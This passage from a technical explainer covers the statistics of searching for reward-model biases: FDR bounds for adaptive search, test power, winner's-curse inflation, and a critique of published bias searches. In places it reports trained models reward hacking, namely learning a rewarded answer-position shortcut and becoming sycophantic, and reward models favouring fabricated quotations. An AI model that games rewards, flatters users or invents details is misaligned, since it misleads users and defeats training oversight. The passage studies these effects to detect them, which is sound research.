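- $P_H(n_{\max})$ is the probability that a null candidate reaches $e_{\max}$ within $n_{\max}$ batches.
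- $\bar{K}$ is again an upper limit on the number of candidates, such as the query budget divided by the batch size. It now affects only the second term, not the e-values that eBH requires.

Simulating null candidates on a computer gives $E_A$ and $P_H$. To guarantee an FDR of at most $\alpha$, the researcher then runs the final step at the adjusted level

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha - \bar{K} P_H(n_{\max})}{E_A},$$

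limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The proof separates two cases. In the first, at least one null candidate reaches $e_{\max}$. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most $\bar{K} P_H(n_{\max})$, and the proof makes the worst-case assumption that every discovery is then false. In the second, all the nulls stay below $e_{\max}$. The eBH argument limits the false share to $\alpha/K_{\text{obs}}$ times the sum of the null e-values. The selector receives the same bin for each of these nulls throughout, so their exact e-values can't have influenced which candidates it tested or how many. Each null e-value can therefore be replaced by its expected value, which is at most $E_A$. There are at most $K_{\text{obs}}$ nulls, so the false share is at most $\alpha E_A$ on average. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

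The proof relies on four assumptions. DISCO must freeze candidates by rules set in advance, and the selector must receive only the bins. Null p-values must follow a known distribution, usually uniform, that doesn't depend on the queries. Each output must depend only on the current query.

The tightness of the bound depends heavily on the settings. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and at most 30 candidates, Madras and colleagues calculate a bound of 0.052 with $\kappa = 0.5$, $e_{\max} = 200$ and $n_{\max} = 3$. With $\kappa = 0.2$ and $e_{\max} = 50$, nulls reach the maximum much more often and the bound rises to 0.12. A refinement that accounts for the query budget lowers this to 0.068. Showing the selector more information also loosens the bound. In one example with three bins, $E_A$ is 5.3 and the bound is 0.28.

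A second theorem gives a guarantee after the search has ended, based on the number of batches and the final bin of each candidate. With probability at least $1 - \bar{K} P_H(n_{\max})$, no null has reached $e_{\max}$. When this holds, the expected false share is at most $\alpha$ times an average over the tested candidates that counts those that reached $e_{\max}$ as zero. The guarantee is therefore better when many candidates reach $e_{\max}$, which allows eBH to run at a more lenient level.

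This version also permits infinitely many bins, which lets the selector see exact e-values and even the target model's answers. The average then uses the actual e-values of all candidates below $e_{\max}$, so a few candidates that end just below it can make the guarantee almost useless. In the experiments, this extra information sometimes led to more discoveries and sometimes to fewer.

### A synthetic test

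Madras and colleagues first tested DISCO on an artificial search problem where the true answers were known. Each candidate was a point in space, and each real behaviour was a region around a centre. Querying a point returned a success or a failure. The success rate was highest at a region's centre and fell to 25% outside it, so a candidate was real if its rate exceeded 25%. Each batch had 30 queries. The goal was coverage, the share of regions in which the search made at least one discovery.

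The researchers compared DISCO with two alternatives. One was eBH with a fixed upper limit on the number of candidates, which gave the search access to exact e-values. The other reported a candidate as soon as its e-value exceeded $1/\alpha$, which limits the chance of reporting any given null to $\alpha$ but does not correct for the number of candidates. An automatic optimiser tuned every method for coverage over 200 runs, and the researchers then ran the best settings 1,000 times with a new random seed.

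DISCO and eBH with a fixed limit kept the average FDR below the target at all four levels tested, from 0.01 to 0.2, while the uncorrected method exceeded it. The uncorrected method had the highest coverage, but among the methods that controlled the FDR, DISCO had clearly better coverage, especially with the guarantee calculated after the search. Coverage was low for every method because the regions were sparse by design.

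The simulation is good evidence that counting only the tested candidates can help. It provides little evidence about whether DISCO's assumptions hold in practice, because it was designed to meet them, with independent queries and exact p-values.

### Adapting DISCO to reward models

The published settings would not suit a search with 320 candidates. They were used in searches of language and image models that allowed at most 8 to 30. If a search tests all 320 and freezes each candidate's e-value just above 50, eBH at level 0.1 yields no discoveries until 64 candidates have reached that value. Freezing at $e_{\max} = 320$ instead reduces the number needed to ten. At $\kappa = 0.5$ and $n_{\max} = 3$, $P_H$ is about 0.00003, so the second term of the bound is only about 0.01.

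Null p-values tend to be larger than uniform ones when a candidate's bias strength is below zero, or when the p-value is the larger of two, from the reward test and the judge test. Madras and colleagues give a version of the bound for such cases, $\alpha + \bar{K}/e_{\max}$, but it exceeds 1 with 320 candidates and $e_{\max} = 320$. Larger p-values only lower the e-value, so these candidates reach $e_{\max}$ no more often than candidates with uniform p-values, and the simulated $P_H$ still applies. Madras and colleagues also show that $E_A$ is at most 1 here. Together, these results give a much lower bound on the FDR, $\alpha + \bar{K} P_H$, which is about 0.11 in the example.

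These methods assume p-values that are valid far into the tail, which a t-test on 32 skewed reward differences may not provide. Sargsyan uses a permutation test that randomly flips the signs of the paired differences. The test is exact for small samples if the differences are symmetric around zero under the null.

DISCO also needs separate prompts for every candidate, because its proof assumes that the results for each null are independent of all the others. Shared prompts or base responses would violate this assumption. One batch of 32 for each of 320 candidates would take 10,240 prompts, compared with 160 for five rounds of shared prompts. The rewriter also must not be given earlier results. Plain eBH allows shared prompts. If a team knows in advance that it will test about 320 candidates, plain eBH is simpler and loses almost nothing, since DISCO's only advantage is that it adjusts to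 the number tested.

The restriction on the selector is probably the hardest to accept. In Wang and colleagues' search, the model that writes variations is given the candidates' history, including how strongly the reward model responded. With DISCO's coarse bins, the writing model would be given only whether a candidate's evidence was weak, moderate or strong. It would also have to propose the first candidates without any scored responses, except those from a separate set that the tests never used.

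Madras and colleagues leave open whether a method like DISCO can allow data reuse and whether it can allow hypotheses to change during the search. The second question matters a great deal for searches that create new hypotheses by varying earlier ones. For now, each variation has to enter as a new candidate with an e-value of 1, even if it differs by one word from a hypothesis whose e-value had reached 40.

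Plain eBH does allow a weaker claim. Suppose a search tests a line of variations, each on fresh prompts, and multiplies their e-values together. If none of the variations is a real bias, every bet was fair or worse, so the product is still a valid e-value. A large product is therefore evidence that at least one variation is a real bias, but the researcher needs new prompts to find out which one.

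## Small effects, weak tests and inflated estimates

Corrections, held-out tests and e-values limit how many false biases a search reports. They do much less to reduce the number of real biases it misses. A candidate bias can also pass a test even though its estimated strength is several times too high.

### How many pairs a test needs

The number of counterfactual pairs that a one-sided test needs is roughly

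$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the true bias strength and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward differences. The critical value $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard errors above zero that an estimate must reach to pass. Estimates scatter around the true value, so the true value has to lie somewhat higher still, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is that extra distance (0.84 for a power of 80%).

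For a bias of 0.1 standard deviations and a threshold of 0.05, this gives $((1.645 + 0.84)/0.1)^2$, or about 620 pairs. The table shows other cases, all at 80% power.

| True bias strength, in standard deviations | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 (ten survivors) | Threshold 0.05/320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 620 | 1,170 | 1,980 |
| 0.2 | 155 | 290 | 490 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 130 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 47 | 79 |

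Halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. Correcting for 320 tests instead of one multiplies that number by only 3.2, so the size of the effect usually matters more than the correction.

With 32 prompts, the smallest effect that a test at the 0.05 level detects with 80% power is $(1.645 + 0.84)/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.44 standard deviations. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations passes the test only 14% of the time. If the search instead keeps the ten candidates with the highest z-scores, and the 319 candidates other than this bias have no effect, the bias reaches the top ten about 10% of the time, even before any correction.

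The judge's test is just as weak. A single verdict has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a winrate of 0.45 is 0.1 standard deviations below an even split. Detecting it also takes about 620 pairs. With 32 pairs, the test reliably detects only winrates below about 0.28.

The smallest effect a test can reliably detect, in reward points, varies a lot between attributes. Wang and colleagues report confidence intervals from about 254 test pairs per rewriter. For one rewriter, these imply standard deviations of about 0.8 points for ending with "Hope this helps!", 2.4 for triple spaces and 6.9 for adding a checklist on how to report misconduct. A test on 32 prompts would reliably detect bias strengths of at least about 0.4, 1.1 and 3 points, respectively.

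Rewriting each response several times reduces the noise, but adding prompts reduces it more. In Wang and colleagues' data, the reward differences from any two rewriters were correlated at slightly over 0.5. At that correlation, averaging three rewrites cuts the variance by only a third, whereas using three times as many prompts would cut it by two thirds.

### The winner's curse

The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

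Suppose none of the 320 candidates has any effect. The highest of 320 random z-scores averages about 2.9, and dividing by $\sqrt{32}$ gives an apparent bias strength of 0.51 standard deviations. The ten highest apparent strengths average about 0.40. The top candidates will therefore look like moderately strong biases even if they are all null.

Estimates of real but small biases are inflated too. On 32 prompts, an estimate has to be at least 0.29 standard deviations to pass at 0.05. If the true value is 0.1, the estimates that pass average 0.38, nearly four times the true value. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error, for magnitude. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. In a two-sided test of the same bias at 0.05, about 7% of significant results have the wrong sign, and this rises to about 21% for a bias of 0.05 standard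 deviations. In a one-sided search for positive biases, a sign error is a false discovery, so the usual corrections cover it, but they don't cover errors of magnitude. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating both risks from a plausible effect size taken from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be inflated.

Noise can also hide a strong bias. In Wang and colleagues' search, "triple spaces between words" had an estimated bias strength of 0.41 on a batch of 32 prompts. On the test set, the estimates from the three rewriters ranged from 1.0 to 1.3. With a standard deviation of 2.4, the standard error on 32 prompts is 0.43, so the first estimate has a p-value of about 0.17. A search that required significance at every step would have dropped this bias, which the researchers considered their most surprising finding.

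Any published estimate therefore has to come from held-out pairs, as the final p-values do. Pooling the original pairs with new ones reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. With 32 original pairs and 128 new ones, a fifth remains, which is 0.1 standard deviations for the best of 320 nulls.

The winner's curse returns if the researcher publishes only the candidates that pass the held-out test. With 128 new pairs and a threshold of 0.005, a bias of 0.2 standard deviations passes 38% of the time, and the estimates that pass average 0.29. Publishing the held-out estimates of all ten survivors, including those that failed the held-out test, avoids this.

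Confidence intervals need the same care. For ten survivors on 128 new pairs, Bonferroni intervals each have a 99.5% confidence level and extend about 0.25 standard deviations either side of the estimate. With 95% probability, all ten contain their true values. If no new data are available, a later method by Benjamini and Yekutieli widens the intervals to allow for selection. When a researcher reports $R$ of $m$ candidates, each interval gets a confidence level of $1 - R\alpha/m$, which limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value to $\alpha$. For ten of 320 candidates at $\alpha$ = 0.05, the level is 99.84%, and on 32 prompts the interval extends 0.56 standard deviations either side. The best of 320 nulls would then typically have an interval from −0.05 to 1.07, which correctly includes zero but is still centred on the inflated estimate.

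### Reading a reward difference

Confirmation tests can also be too sensitive. Pairs are easy to produce, and with enough of them a trivial effect becomes significant. Suppose an attribute raises the reward by 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. On 10,000 pairs the standard error is 0.018, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. Hardly any edit leaves the average reward exactly unchanged, so a large enough test against zero will confirm almost every attribute whose true effect is positive, however small.

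Fein and colleagues found such an effect when they tested whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations were statistically significant for every reward model, with an average size of about 0.1 across 4,800 responses. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks. (Some individual language models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variance.)

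To judge whether an effect is trivial, a researcher has to know how strong a preference the reward difference implies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.05 means the higher-scoring response is preferred 51% of the time, while 0.24 gives about 56% and 1.2 about 77%. These percentages are meaningful only for reward models trained with that formula, and even then they describe the model's implied preferences, which may differ from people's actual preferences.

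Converting an average reward difference into a preference probability adds another problem, because the formula is not linear. If an attribute adds 1.2 points to every response, the preference for it is always 77%. If it adds 12 points on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest, the average difference is still 1.2 points, but the average preference is only 55%. For triple spaces, with an average difference near 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4, the average preference would be about 66% if the differences are normally distributed. It is better to convert each pair separately and then average the probabilities.

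Even the sign of an average can mislead, because a few large losses can outweigh many small wins (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). If an attribute raises the reward by 0.5 points on nine prompts in ten and lowers it by 6 on the tenth, its bias strength is −0.15, even though the reward model usually favors it.

A preference rate of 50% isn't always the right standard either. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a model's preference rate for a feature should be close to the human rate. In a sample of the training data for their reward models, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used lists or similar formatting. On counterfactual pairs, models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of responses, so the gap only roughly measures the models' excess preference.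 But people also like structure, so a positive bias strength for it is partly correct.

Another option is to divide the reward difference by a standard deviation, but the choice of standard deviation matters. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward differences shows how easy an effect is to detect. In Wang and colleagues' results for one rewriter, the misconduct checklist raises the reward by 2.07 points and "Hope this helps!" raises it by 0.96. In standard deviations, the checklist's effect is only 0.3, while the phrase's is 1.2. The phrase raises the reward by about a point on nearly every response, while the checklist raises it a lot on some responses and lowers it on others.

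To judge how much a bias could influence training, it is better to compare its effect with the standard deviation of rewards among ordinary answers to the same prompt. A gain of 1.2 points moves a median answer to the 62nd percentile if that standard deviation is 4 points, and to the 88th if it is 1 point. This comparison is closer to how developers use the scores. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the ranking matters. The standard form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers to one prompt. Dividing a bias's effect by the standard deviation also lets researchers compare reward models with different scales.

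### Testing against a smallest effect of interest

Once the researcher has decided which effects are too small to matter, the test can take this into account. The smallest effect of interest, $\delta$, replaces zero in the null hypothesis, which becomes "the bias strength is $\delta$ or below". The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\text{mean reward difference} - \delta}{\text{standard error}},$$

and the resulting p-values go into the usual corrections unchanged.

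Suppose the threshold is $\delta$ = 0.2, a preference of about 55%. One of Wang and colleagues' candidate biases is telling people who believe in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism. With one rewriter, its strength was 0.24, with a 95% interval of ±0.22, so the standard error is about 0.11. Tested against zero, t is 2.1 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02. Tested against 0.2, t and the p-value are both about 0.36. This estimate is some evidence of a positive effect, but not that the effect is large enough to matter. The other two rewriters gave estimates of 0.39 and 1.05. For triple spaces, the middle of the three estimates is 1.20 ± 0.29, which gives a t of 6.8 against 0.2 and 4.8 against 0.5.

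A stricter null hypothesis requires more pairs, because $d - \delta$ replaces $d$ in the sample-size formula. With a standard deviation of 1.8 and a threshold of 0.005, detecting a true bias of 0.5 points takes about 150 pairs against a null of zero and about 420 against a null of 0.2 points.

A margin also lets researchers show that a bias is negligible. If the whole confidence interval lies below a margin of 0.2, say from −0.1 to 0.1, they can rule out a bias that matters. An interval from −0.4 to 0.9 is too wide to tell either way. A non-significant result against zero can't show that a bias is negligible, because the test may have been too weak to detect a larger one.

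The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, and a wide one makes the test easy to pass. Fein and colleagues used a margin of 5 percentage points to check that removing biases from reward models had not made them much less accurate on a standard benchmark. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at most, so the models passed easily. However, the top five reward models on that benchmark's leaderboard are only about 5 points apart, so a model that dropped from first place to fifth might also have passed.

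### Which biases reach the trained model

The choice of $\delta$ depends on how much training amplifies a small bias, which in theory can be a lot. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. As Shapira and colleagues explain, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If an attribute adds $g$ points to every response that has it and is unrelated to anything else that affects the reward, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a response having the attribute by $e^{\beta g}$.

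Wang and colleagues found the conspiracy attribute ($g$ = 0.24) in 33% of sampled responses before any rewriting. The formula gives 39% at $\beta$ = 1 and about 85% at $\beta$ = 10. A reward model that prefers the attribute only 56% of the time could thus make it appear in most responses. Small biases can also add up. If ten attributes each add 0.12 points and their effects are additive, a response with all ten gains 1.2 points.

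The main counterargument is that a model has to produce an attribute before training can reward it. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in an attribute's frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its original frequency, so very rare attributes barely change unless the optimization pressure is strong. Triple spaces appeared in essentially none of Wang and colleagues' sampled responses. If the true rate were one in a million, the formula would still give a rate of 14% at $\beta$ = 10, but a real training run of 100,000 responses would probably contain no example to reinforce. Wang and colleagues warn that a trained model may not learn some of the biases they found for this reason. A bias of 0.24 in a common attribute may therefore matter more than one of 1.2 in an attribute that the model never uses.

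The formula omits other influences on the actual change, including the model's capacity, the training procedure and how rewards vary across responses (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). The reward gap in the model's own outputs can also differ from the bias strength on counterfactual pairs, because attributes occur together with other features. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) describe an attribute that rose from 19% of responses to nearly all of them in training, although its average reward gap was only 0.61 points. But best-of-N selection made the attribute more common even with reward models that had no preference for it, because it accompanied better answers. Under strong optimization pressure, a few responses with extremely high rewards can also outweigh the average.

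Experiments confirm that reward biases can reach trained models. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the rewards of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. An average over all the prompts would have hidden these opposite changes.

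The triple-space bias is an even clearer case of large effects cancelling out in an average. Across Wang and colleagues' twenty topics, it ranges from +2.37 points on conspiracy theories to −3.68 on workplace emails, but averages only 0.07. An auditor who pooled all the topics would probably dismiss it.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a bias by altering different shares of preference labels to favour job recommendations that match gender stereotypes. They trained reward models on the labels, then fine-tuned language models on the responses with the highest rewards. With standard reward models, stereotyped recommendations increased with the share of altered labels, and the effect carried over to film recommendations. With rewards built from separately scored criteria, which couldn't directly represent which gender a recommendation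 favoured, the rate of stereotyped recommendations barely changed. The responses were selected from a fixed pool, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model keeps generating new responses during training.

Removing a bias provides a different kind of evidence. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edited a reward model to depend less on features such as length and agreement with the user. Language models trained with GRPO on the edited rewards were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained on the original rewards, and their answers were of similar quality according to a language model judge. But these results are weak evidence about small biases, because the original reward model was severely biased. On a test set where style conflicted with people's preferences, it chose the preferred response only 20% of the time.

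Removing a weak bias can have little benefit. When Fein and colleagues removed length bias from five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same maths question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the best of 64 answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The outcome also depends on the language model. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained several models on maths questions where choosing option A was a rewarded shortcut. Many learned to favour option A even when the correct answers were in random positions, but when this bias appeared and how strong it became varied substantially between models.

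Nobody seems to have measured the bias strengths of many attributes and then checked which ones became more common in training, so there is no tested threshold below which a bias is safe. The formula can provide a starting point. If a developer trains at $\beta$ = 10 and will tolerate a doubling of an attribute's odds, $\delta$ is $\ln 2 / 10$, or about 0.07 points. With a standard deviation of 1.8, detecting a bias of that size against zero at the 0.05 level takes about 4,100 pairs. A test that large may be worthwhile for attributes that are already common in the model's responses, with a separate test for each important topic. For attributes that almost never occur, a much larger $\delta$ is reasonable.

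## Published searches for reward model biases and how they tested their findings

Wang and colleagues confirmed ten biases in the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. Their paper gives results for every candidate that reached the final test, including seven that failed. The numbers here come from the February 2026 preprint. The version later published at ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same abstract.

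### From 6,400 attributes to ten biases

The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and ran a separate search on each. In the first round, they measured 64 attributes on 16 prompts and kept 16 of the attributes. In each of the next four rounds, a language model wrote four variations of each remaining attribute, and the researchers measured the variations and the attributes they came from on 32 new prompts. They therefore tested up to 320 attributes per topic, or up to 6,400 in total. The last round kept about ten per topic.

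The search ran no significance tests in these rounds. It dropped candidates with bias strengths below zero, starting with the lowest, but never more than 40% of all candidates. A similar rule removed candidates with high judge winrates. The search then kept the candidates on or near the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on this frontier if no other candidate is better on one of the two measures and at least as good on the other.

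Validation used held-out prompts and three rewriters instead of one. Each attribute had to pass one one-sided t-test for the reward and another for the judge, both at 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes entering validation on that topic. With ten attributes, the threshold is 0.005. Wang and colleagues pooled the results of the three rewriters for these tests. If they counted three rewrites of one response as three independent observations, the tests were too lenient. The correlation between rewriters is about 0.5, so the true variance of the mean would be twice the value used in the test, and an attribute with no effect would pass a nominal threshold of 0.005 about 3% of the time.

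Usually, up to five attributes per topic passed. The researchers then removed by hand any near-duplicates and any attributes that people would not find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from seven topics, which they committed to testing on a third set of prompts not used in the search.

The final test used about 254 prompts per candidate and treated each rewriter separately. A candidate needed support from at least two of the three rewriters. The threshold was 0.01 after correction, for both the reward and the judge. Ten candidates from five topics passed. By the median of the three rewriters' estimates, the strongest was suggesting a mental health professional to someone who asks about a conspiracy theory (2.80 points), and the weakest was praising that person's vigilance (0.39 points). Others included inventing a quotation from an official (1.24) and claiming that the assistant learns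 continuously (0.84).

Because the test data were new, the correction had to cover only the 17 candidates. Six of the ten would have passed at 0.01 even with a correction for all 6,400 attributes.

Wang and colleagues also followed up on the invented quotation. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering specific false details about a made-up event. Its bias strength was 2.52 ± 0.51 and its judge winrate was 0.16. The search had evidently found a special case of a wider preference, so a true discovery can still describe the underlying bias too narrowly.

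Their comparison of search designs is much weaker evidence. Five rounds appeared to do better than three, and three better than one, but they ran each design only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare. They say firm conclusions would need more runs.

### Why passing both tests needs no extra correction

Each of the 17 candidates has two tests, one for the reward and one for the judge, but they don't require a correction for 34 tests. Wang and colleagues' definition of a bias requires both conditions, so a claim of bias is false if either condition fails.

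Suppose the claim about a candidate is false because its bias strength is zero. The researcher reports it only if both tests pass, so the reward test must pass, and the probability of that is at most $\alpha$. The result of the judge's test can only make a report less likely. If the judge's part is the false one, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. Either way,

$$P(\text{both pass}) \le P(\text{the test of the false part passes}) \le \alpha.$$

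This holds however the two tests are correlated, and it justifies using the larger of a candidate's two p-values. The conspiracy attribute about vigilance has corrected p-values of 0.0043 for the reward and about $10^{-23}$ for the judge, so its p-value for the combined claim is 0.0043.

Requiring an effect to pass both tests lowers power. If each test detects a real effect with probability 0.8 and the two are independent, a real effect passes both only 64% of the time.

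The argument would fail if a candidate had to pass only one of the two tests to be reported. A researcher who reports any attribute that either raises the reward or lowers the judge's preference gives each null candidate two chances to pass, and so has to correct for 34 tests. A reader who treats the two results for each candidate as separate findings has to make the same correction. The larger correction makes no difference here, since all 25 individual passes in the final results remain significant at 0.01.

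### The seven candidates that failed

The table gives the estimates from the three rewriters, always in the same order, and the corrected p-values.

| Attribute | Bias strength | Judge winrate | p-value, reward | p-value, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a "Notes" section to the documentation in code | 0.77, 0.56, 0.26 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.074 | 0.094 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | below 0.001 | 1 |
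| Claims to have run a search and reports findings | 2.68, 0.19, 0.67 | 0.56, 0.46, 0.34 | 0.021 | 1 |
| Uses terms from cognitive psychology | 2.22, 0.42, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.23 | 0.57 | below 0.001 |
| Includes a "What would change my view" sentence | 3.08, 1.99, 1.71 | 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Offers a silent variant of each video idea | 3.06, 2.01, 0.01 | 0.42, 0.51, 0.44 | below 0.001 | 1 |
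| Uses long bullet points for TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | 0.088 | below 0.001 |

"Hope this helps!" looks most like a false discovery, but only in the claim that the judge dislikes it. It had to pass a validation test showing that dislike, but on new prompts its winrate was 0.50 with every rewriter. The intervals run from 0.44 to 0.56, so the judge could still dislike it slightly, but the validation result was probably due to chance.

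The reward model clearly prefers the phrase. Adding it raises the reward by nearly a point, which means the model prefers the version with the phrase about 70% of the time, while the judge has no preference. Many people would call that a bias, since the model rewards something of no value. It fails to qualify here only because Wang and colleagues' definition requires the judge to dislike the attribute. It would probably qualify under Bharadwaj and colleagues' standard, which compares the model's preference rate with the human one.

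All twelve estimates for the four candidates that failed the reward test are positive. If none of the four had any effect, and the estimates from any two rewriters had a correlation of 0.5, this would happen about once in 250 times. At least one of the four is therefore probably real, though the test can't identify which.

These candidates failed partly because the final test was stricter than validation. The significance threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.01, and the correction covered 17 candidates instead of about ten. The final test also required support from two rewriters instead of using a pooled average, so a very large effect with one rewriter was no longer enough. Together, these changes meant that a candidate needed a p-value of at most 0.0003 with each of two rewriters. The terms from cognitive psychology failed even though their one-sided p-values before correction were below 0.05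 with all three rewriters.

The long bullet points show how weak such a test can be. The first rewriter's estimate passed easily and the second was close to zero, so the outcome depended on the third, which was 0.99 ± 0.69. If the true bias with that rewriter were 0.99 points, the candidate would have passed only about a quarter of the time.

The judge's test also missed moderate effects. With 254 pairs and a threshold of 0.0003, it could reliably detect only winrates below about 0.37. A judge that preferred the original version 55% of the time would almost never have produced a significant result. The judge may well mildly disfavor the silent video ideas, which had winrates of 0.42, 0.51 and 0.44.

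A failed test means only that the evidence did not meet the standard. None of the four reward failures has a confidence interval nearly narrow and low enough to show that the effect is negligible. For the "Notes" section, the first rewriter's interval runs from 0.35 to 1.19 points.

### Two descriptions of one correction

Wang and colleagues' appendix describes the final Bonferroni correction in two conflicting ways. According to the text, they corrected within each topic, which would mean multiplying p-values by two or three, but according to the caption to the full results, they multiplied by 17. P-values recalculated from the published intervals match a factor of 17.

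At the chosen threshold of 0.01, both corrections confirm the same ten candidates. Two more narrowly miss the threshold under the correction per topic. Long bullet points have a p-value of 0.0104 for the reward, and the "Notes" section has a p-value of 0.0111 for the judge. At a threshold of 0.05, the correction per topic would confirm these two as well, for a total of twelve, while the other correction would still confirm ten.

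If the tests are valid, multiplying by 17 limits the chance of any false discovery in the whole list to 1%. Correcting within each topic limits that chance to 1% per topic, and so to 7% across the seven topics.

### How the search reached triple spaces

The line of attributes that led from a typo to triple spaces came from the political opinions topic. The table gives the estimates for the line's four generations, each from that round's batch of prompts.

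| Attribute | Bias strength | Judge winrate |
|---|---|---|
| Contains minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| Contains repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Contains extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes survived despite their negative bias strengths because the search also selected for a low judge winrate. No candidate can have a winrate below 0.00, so doubled words were on the Pareto frontier unless another candidate also scored 0.00 and had a higher reward. A search that kept only attributes with positive bias strengths would have dropped this line of attributes in the first round.

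Changing extra spacing to triple spaces halved the estimated bias strength, but with only 32 prompts, that drop could easily be due to chance. The search kept the triple-space variation because the judge's preference against it was much stronger.

On the final test, triple spaces had a judge winrate of 0.02 with every rewriter and a corrected p-value for the reward of about $5 \times 10^{-13}$. The test prompts were not used to find the attribute, so the way it was found does not weaken this result. Proposing it did take a good deal of luck, however, because the original responses contained no triple spaces and a proposer that only describes what it reads could not have suggested them directly.

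The test confirmed the bias for political questions only. Across all 20 topics, the 95% interval was entirely above zero for eleven, entirely below zero for seven, and included zero for two. The discovery is true as stated, but a general claim that Skywork-V2-8B gives higher scores to responses with triple spaces would be false for more than a third of the topics.

### Three other searches

Other researchers have also had language models propose biases, with quite different standards of proof. He and colleagues used their trained explainers to look for biases in three reward models. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in language models that act as judges, reading two answers and choosing the better one. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide on job, loan and university applications, and looked for influences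 on these decisions that were missing from the models' written reasoning.

| Search | Source of candidates | Data for the deciding test | Correction for many tests | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scored responses, then variations; up to 320 per topic | About 254 unseen prompts per candidate | Bonferroni | Bias strength and judge winrate for all 17 candidates |
| He and colleagues | 50 pairs of scored responses per reward model | The same pairs, rewritten | None | None for individual biases |
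| Lai and colleagues | Pairs that the target model misjudged, over up to four rounds | A separate benchmark, reused in every round | None in the rule for keeping a bias | Average rise in error rate for each model |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 30 applications per task | 766 to 2,500 applications per candidate | Bonferroni | Change in acceptance rate for each bias |

He and colleagues kept a proposed bias only if the reward model disagreed with people about the pair it came from and the proposal passed both rewriting checks, adding the feature and removing it. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the proposals, which left six biases for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, restating the user's situation, and adding precise ranges of uncertainty.

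Each proposal therefore had to pass both checks on the same pair it was based on. An edit with no systematic effect would pass about a quarter of the time, if rewards are as likely to rise as to fall and the two checks are independent. Requiring the reward model to disagree with people is a sensible filter for harmful preferences, but it also shrinks the sample. If a reward model disagrees with people on three pairs in ten, only 15 of the 50 pairs can contribute. The paper's significance tests, which use 300 response pairs and three training runs, compare the explainer with other methods and don't test any single bias.

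A retraining experiment gives some indirect support for the list as a whole. He and colleagues retrained RM-Mistral-7B on examples in which the worse answer had one of the six features. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The larger gain is hard to explain if all six biases were false, but one or two real ones might be enough to produce it.

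Lai and colleagues started with seven known biases and had a stronger language model rewrite wrong answers to include them. When the target model chose a wrong answer, they asked it to explain its choice and had the stronger model search the explanations for new biases. To test a candidate bias, they rewrote the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, to include the suspected feature. They kept the candidate if the target model made more errors than on the original benchmark. Across seven target models, they kept 197 biases.

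Any increase in the error rate was enough to pass, so a feature with no effect would pass almost half the time. Suppose a benchmark has 600 pairs and a meaningless edit flips one verdict in ten, with either direction equally likely. The error rate would then typically change by about 1.3 percentage points, and the features with no effect that pass would show an average increase of about 1 point.

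The actual rises averaged 6.9 points over the seven models, which is far too much for chance alone. Some of the rise may come from the rewriting itself, although Lai and colleagues report checks that rule out longer responses and altered answers as the cause. The average also cannot show how many of the biases are real. Every bias might add 6.9 points, or half might add 12.8 points while the other half are null candidates that appear to add 1. The averages are somewhat inflated too, because they come from the same benchmark used to select the biases.

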